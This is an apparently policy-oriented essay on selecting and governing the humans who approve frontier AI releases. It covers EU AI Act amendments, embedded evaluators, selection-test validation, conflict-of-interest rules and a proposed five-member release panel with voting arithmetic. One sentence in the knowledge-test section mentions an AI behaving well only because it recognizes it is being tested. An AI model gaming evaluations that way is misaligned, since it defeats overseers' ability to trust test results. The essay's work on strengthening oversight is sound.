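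The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, standalone systems now have until December 2, 2027, so that technical standards and guidelines can be ready first. AI inside regulated products has longer, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The Act doesn't say how much competence is "necessary", so much will depend on the standards and guidelines.

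The same amendments weakened the broader duty on AI literacy. Organizations must still support AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to guarantee a sufficient level for each person. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in its summary *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), expects that in practice organizations will document training programs rather than certify individuals. The stricter competence duties for high-risk systems remain.

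Little of this covers the people who approve frontier models. The duty in Article 26 of the AI Act applies to whoever uses a high-risk system, so it includes a bank employee who supervises credit scoring but not the executive who released the underlying model. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also keeps the exemption for research, testing and development before a system goes on the market.

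### Who would judge under the 2026 proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that developers must slow down, and proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with about as much access as an employee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The plan would let government block risky training, and some official would have to judge when to do so.

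In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposes a guardrail under which independent experts can check that developers are managing their risks. He also wants elected governments to shape AI's future. He doesn't explain in the statement how the experts would be chosen.

Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), embedded evaluators need much the same expertise and independence that the company already requires of outside reviewers, but they only advise. The person who signs off on a release has no such criteria to meet. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions.

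People also dispute whether the evaluators are independent enough. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. METR had a different problem with its October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

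SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point seems the most serious, because an overseer with social ties to the company and a binding vote may be a better check than one without ties that can only publish a redacted report.

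### What a defense of a criterion needs

Psychologists have professional rules for justifying a selection test, and a developer could apply them to its tests for overseers. The main American statement of these rules is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. The American Psychological Association approved the fifth edition in 2018. The central idea of the *Principles*, which the National Research Council quotes from an earlier edition, is that employers need evidence that a selection procedure is related to the job.

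The National Academies' *Personnel Selection in the Pattern Evidence Domain of Forensic Science* (2017), from a workshop on choosing people who compare fingerprints and similar evidence, lists the steps for creating a selection test. The employer analyzes the job, develops a test, decides how to measure performance, checks the test against that measure, puts the test into practice and documents everything. Someone hiring release officers can do all of this except check the test against performance, because a well-judged approval looks the same as a lucky one. The test must then be justified by content validity and by results from other jobs, which makes the job analysis more important than usual.

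Job analyses consist largely of experts' opinions, and *Job Analysis Ratings and Criterion-Related Validity* points out that researchers have mostly judged the accuracy of these opinions by whether the experts agree with each other. Experts at one company could easily agree on a mistaken picture of the job. A partial remedy is to make the analysis specific enough to test. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) expects a job analysis to support hypotheses about which test should predict which measure of performance. The statement that release officers need good judgment is too vague for this, but somebody could check in five years whether people who find more planted errors in mock reports write approvals that outside experts fault less often.

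A developer should also write down how much harm each kind of mistake would do before it sets a pass mark, since wrongly rejecting someone matters far more in a pool of six than in a pool of a thousand.

Finally, people need a way to appeal, even against apparently simple checks. Of the 192 researchers whom the FBI rejected for work with dangerous pathogens, 58 appealed and 22 won. So at least 11% of the rejections were overturned, even though applicants could only contest factual errors. The National Research Council recommended that appeals also consider the circumstances, such as how long ago an offense happened. It thought this was practical because there were so few rejections, and there would be even fewer among AI overseers.

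### Conflicts of interest and shared decisions

Betrayal is so rare that screening for it can produce hundreds of false alarms. A rule against conflicts of interest avoids this problem. It excludes anyone who holds stock, for instance, which the developer can check without predicting which stockholders would misuse the post. Nobody seems to have shown that approvers with stock approve more dangerous models. But the missile officers who cheated for promotion are one of several examples of incentives leading ordinary people to do wrong, so the presumption against a large stake seems fair.

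A disclosure form for overseers should ask about close relationships, other employers and political commitments that bear on the decision, as well as financial interests. The National Research Council cites an analysis of about 170 Americans who spied against their country. In the cases since 1990, only one person acted for money alone, while 57% acted solely from divided loyalties. Most answers on the form shouldn't disqualify anyone, since nearly everybody in this field knows somebody at a rival company. The developer can instead ask the person to sit out a particular decision.

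A rule that no overseer may hold equity in the AI company would exclude almost all of its senior employees, including many who understand its models best. It is more realistic to apply the rule to enough overseers that the others can't approve a release without them.

Requiring more than one person to decide is probably the best-supported criterion, because it works even if every test of character fails. The EU's rule for biometric matches is a small legal precedent. As the earlier arithmetic showed, most of the benefit depends on the people deciding not sharing a cause of error. In an emergency, however, one person should be able to stop a system alone.

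### Tests of knowledge and judgment

A test of domain knowledge is easy to defend as a minimum requirement. Overseers can't judge whether an AI's good test result means anything unless they understand how it could behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. In ordinary jobs, knowledge tests predict performance nearly as well as structured interviews. As with the reactor exams, though, the developer should set a pass mark and ignore differences above it.

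Mock cases test more because the candidate has to use the knowledge. A release approver could review a mock risk report with planted flaws, but the test needs enough flaws to distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose there are 4, all equally hard to find, and the pass mark is 3. A candidate who finds 90% of flaws on average will pass about 95% of the time, but one who finds only half will still pass 31% of the time. With 12 flaws spread over several reports and a pass mark of 9, those pass rates become about 97% and 7%. Some of the reports should be sound, so that a candidate who objects to everything also fails.

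For an engineer on call, unannounced drills during real shifts are the closest available thing to a sample of the job.

Candidates will prepare for these assessments, and whether that matters depends on what they have to learn to pass. Someone who spends three months learning to find statistical errors in risk reports becomes a better overseer, so the developer can publish the syllabus and old reports as long as outsiders write new reports for each test. Rehearsing answers about integrity for that long only makes a candidate better at interviews, which is a good reason to give work samples more weight than questions about character.

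A structured interview is still worth using to choose among people who have passed, although it may predict their everyday performance far better than how they will make grave decisions. Interviewers could ask every candidate to describe a time when they delayed something important, then check the story with people who were there.

A long record of scored forecasts is good evidence that someone is well calibrated on short-term questions, but not on rare disasters or the pace of AI progress. A developer should show approvers their scores, but it shouldn't appoint or dismiss anyone on those scores alone.

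### Staying fit for the post

The nuclear programs offer decent evidence for continuous fitness review if the aim is to notice exhaustion, drinking or illness, not to detect traitors. Colleagues need some training to notice these problems, since the National Research Council cites research suggesting that untrained people tend to miss the warning signs.

Disability and privacy law restricts how a company can collect health information about overseers. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers from requiring a medical examination before making a job offer. After an offer, they may require one if everyone entering the same job has to take it. They may examine existing staff only if the examination is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In the EU, data protection law gives health information special protection, and an employee's consent is usually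 a poor basis for collecting it because the employee can't easily refuse.

The objection holds for broad medical questionnaires and exclusions by diagnosis. It is weaker against a review of whether the person can do the listed tasks, in which an independent doctor tells the employer only "fit", "unfit" or "fit with changes". Such a review would also encourage people to be honest about their health. Even the FBI check on pathogen researchers doesn't disqualify people for depression, bipolar disorder or voluntary treatment.

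Airline pilots have a useful model for handling problems that fall short of illness. The National Research Council describes a committee of trained volunteers from the pilots' union who deal with conflicts and stress when colleagues think a pilot shouldn't be flying. The volunteers are independent of management, promise strict confidentiality and keep no written records. Management supports them partly because they save money. But outsiders can't tell how often the volunteers miss a problem, so an AI developer would also need a formal review.

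Periodic requalification checks skills rather than health. US reactor operators take an operating test every year, and the effect of the bias game on a new task seemed to fade within weeks. A yearly set of new mock cases seems reasonable for release approvers, who otherwise get very little practice. Engineers who watch for rare faults probably need short practice sessions far more often. No good evidence supports any exact interval, so the developer should treat its first choice as provisional.

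### Showing a willingness to refuse

There is only weak evidence for making a demonstrated willingness to refuse a firm requirement for approvers, although an approver who finds every flaw and then signs anyway is useless. Almost no experiment has measured this willingness, and candidates risk nothing by refusing in an exercise. Few people have ever refused when doing so seriously harmed their own interests. Requiring such a record would exclude sound people who never needed to refuse, and favor some who quarrel with everybody.

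It makes more sense to treat a real refusal as a point in a candidate's favor and to make refusing less risky for whoever gets the post. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have protection against retaliation (including lawsuits), funding that continues after an unwelcome finding, and prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board. These conditions could be adapted for approvers. An approver with a fixed term, guaranteed pay and direct access to the board needs less courage to refuse than one whose boss sets their bonus.

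### Criteria that fail

Personality cutoffs fail because the evidence on which traits help varies by job, and even low neuroticism, the trait with the best record, has only a modest effect. Clinical questionnaires also raise legal problems. In 2005 a US appeals court treated the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory as a medical examination, so employers can't use it to screen applicants. Mental illness would also be a poor sign of danger, because the National Research Council cites research finding that it is no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population.

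Lie detection is worse because betrayal is so rare. The National Research Council rejected the polygraph for security screening and found too little good research to support brain scans as a replacement. US law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs on applicants. Integrity questionnaires are legal and predict ordinary misconduct at work, but no published research connects them with espionage or sabotage. A developer could use one when hiring labellers, but it would be a mistake to use it to reassure the board.

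The table shows how the criteria apply to the four roles.

| Criterion | Strength of the evidence | Labeller | Release approver | Engineer on call | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent co-deciders | Strong, if errors are independent | Several people per item | Required | Not for stopping a system | Required |
| No disqualifying conflict | Moderate | Rarely relevant | Required for enough of the panel | Disclosure | Required |
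| Tested domain knowledge | Moderate, as a minimum | For specialist work | Required | Required | Basic level |
| Simulator or mock cases | Moderate | Hidden items with known answers | Mock risk reports | Unannounced drills | Useful |
| Continuous fitness review | Moderate for impairment, weak for betrayal | Accuracy checks only | Required | Required | Required |
| Periodic requalification | Moderate, but the interval is a guess | Through hidden items | Yearly | More often | Yearly |
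| Structured interview | Moderate for everyday work, weak for grave decisions | Unnecessary | For choosing among finalists | For choosing among finalists | One source among several |
| Scored forecasts | Moderate on short questions | Optional | Feedback, without a cutoff | Little use | Feedback, without a cutoff |
| Willingness to refuse | Weak | Option to say "can't tell" | A point in a candidate's favor | Willingness to stop a system | A point in a candidate's favor |
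| Personality cutoffs | Weak and inconsistent | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Lie detection | Fails for rare betrayal | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The entries for principals are the most speculative, because nobody has yet held such a post over a very powerful AI.

### A release panel of five

Suppose a developer wants to replace its single release officer with a panel of five. It would start by interviewing everyone who has recently approved a release or reviewed a risk report, including outside reviewers and people who argued against a release. It would use these interviews to list the tasks involved, such as finding gaps in an argument, deciding what an ambiguous test result implies and withholding approval while colleagues wait. Staff and outsiders should then rate the tasks separately, because a combined average would hide disagreements between them, such as staff rating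 speed highly when outsiders don't.

The next step is to divide the required knowledge among the seats. One member might specialize in capability evaluations, another in security, another in biological risk and another in how customers use the models. The fifth could come from a field that has long dealt with rare disasters, such as nuclear licensing. At most two members would be employees, and the other three would have no financial interest in the company.

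A single set of criteria could produce five similar people. To avoid this, the developer should require all five to pass the same minimum tests, which ensure that they can read a risk report, and then select for differences in training, employer and sources of information. It could check for uniformity by comparing which planted flaws the members miss. If all five miss the same two flaws, the panel is worse than one whose members each miss three different ones, because nobody on it catches those two.

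Selection would then go in this order:

1. Candidates disclose their interests and relationships, and the selectors check what they can against records.
2. Candidates take the knowledge test and review the mock reports with 12 planted flaws.
3. Those who pass have a structured interview, with questions taken from the job analysis.
4. The selectors appoint five members and two deputies, for a single term of perhaps four years.
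5. Anyone whom the selectors reject gets written reasons and can appeal to someone who took no part in the decision.

A single term removes the incentive to please whoever controls reappointment. Deputies make it easier for a member to take sick leave or sit out a decision.

The panel also needs a voting rule. Suppose each member wrongly approves a dangerous model 10% of the time and wrongly refuses a safe one 10% of the time, independently. If approval requires all five votes, the panel will block about 41% of safe models, and the company would soon press for a weaker panel. If four votes are enough, it will block about 8% of safe models and wrongly approve about 0.05% of dangerous ones. That last figure is much too low, because members will share some errors. Still, four of five looks like a reasonable rule, and under it the two employees can't approve a release without at least two of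 the outsiders.

Each member would write down a verdict and a probability before the discussion. "I can't assess this" would count as a refusal, so nobody would have to pretend to follow an argument. Any member could pause a deployed model until the panel meets.

Removal rules need as much thought as appointment rules. An overseer would be removed for hiding a serious conflict of interest, or for failing requalification twice, after a chance to retrain. An overseer who was ill or exhausted would be suspended on full pay while a deputy filled in. Refusing a release would never be a ground for removal, even if the model later proved to be safe. An outside reviewer would have to approve any removal within a year of a refusal, to avoid repeating the Hering case.

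A five-member panel would always be too small for a statistical check of the selection tests, but several developers using similar tests could pool the grades that outside experts give their panels' reasoning.

### Who selects the selectors

The weakest point of this design is who appoints the selectors. If the chief executive does, the panel's independence depends on the chief executive's restraint, and tests only limit the choice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a broader version of this objection, asking whether the AI industry should police itself at all and pointing out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

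Somebody always has to appoint the first body, so no arrangement ends the regress of who selects the selectors. The nuclear programs end the chain at a senior officer. A developer can do better by dividing the work. Outside psychologists and evaluators could write the tests, the company could nominate two members of a five-person panel, a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could choose the other three, and a separate person could hear appeals. Someone who wanted to fill the panel with allies would then have to influence several institutions. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each appointment would make such influence easier to notice.

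A more radical view is that the people who bear the risk should choose overseers by election or lottery instead of by tests. This is partly right, because how much risk of catastrophe the public should accept is a political question, and passing an exam doesn't give someone the right to answer it for everyone else. But whether a particular model exceeds an agreed level of risk is mostly a technical question, and an elected overseer who couldn't understand the report would have to trust the company's summary. So an elected government could set the limit, and a panel of people who have passed the tests could apply it.

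The two questions can't be fully separated, because when the evidence is ambiguous, as with the estimates of Anthropic's research speed that fell just below the threshold, the panel's attitude to risk will affect its verdict. That is a good argument for including some members the public chooses, directly or through its representatives.

A lottery can be combined with tests. Classical Athens filled most of its offices by lot but required those selected to pass a hearing on their eligibility, and it elected its generals because that job needed skill. A developer could likewise draw its panel at random from everyone who passed its tests. Suppose 12 people qualify for a panel of 5, and 4 of them would approve anything the chief executive wanted. A chief executive who picked the panel could seat all 4, enough to approve any release. A random draw would seat all 4 only about 1% of the time. The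 developer could no longer use interviews to favor the best candidates, but that loss seems small because interviews may predict these decisions poorly. Reserving seats for particular kinds of expertise would also be harder, unless several people qualified for each.

The case for having governments or voters choose is much stronger for the principal of a very powerful AI, because the principal would decide what the AI should aim for as well as how much risk to take. Doing well on tests can't justify giving anyone that authority. Governments or voters could still use the criteria to exclude candidates who have a large financial stake or who won't share the decision with others.
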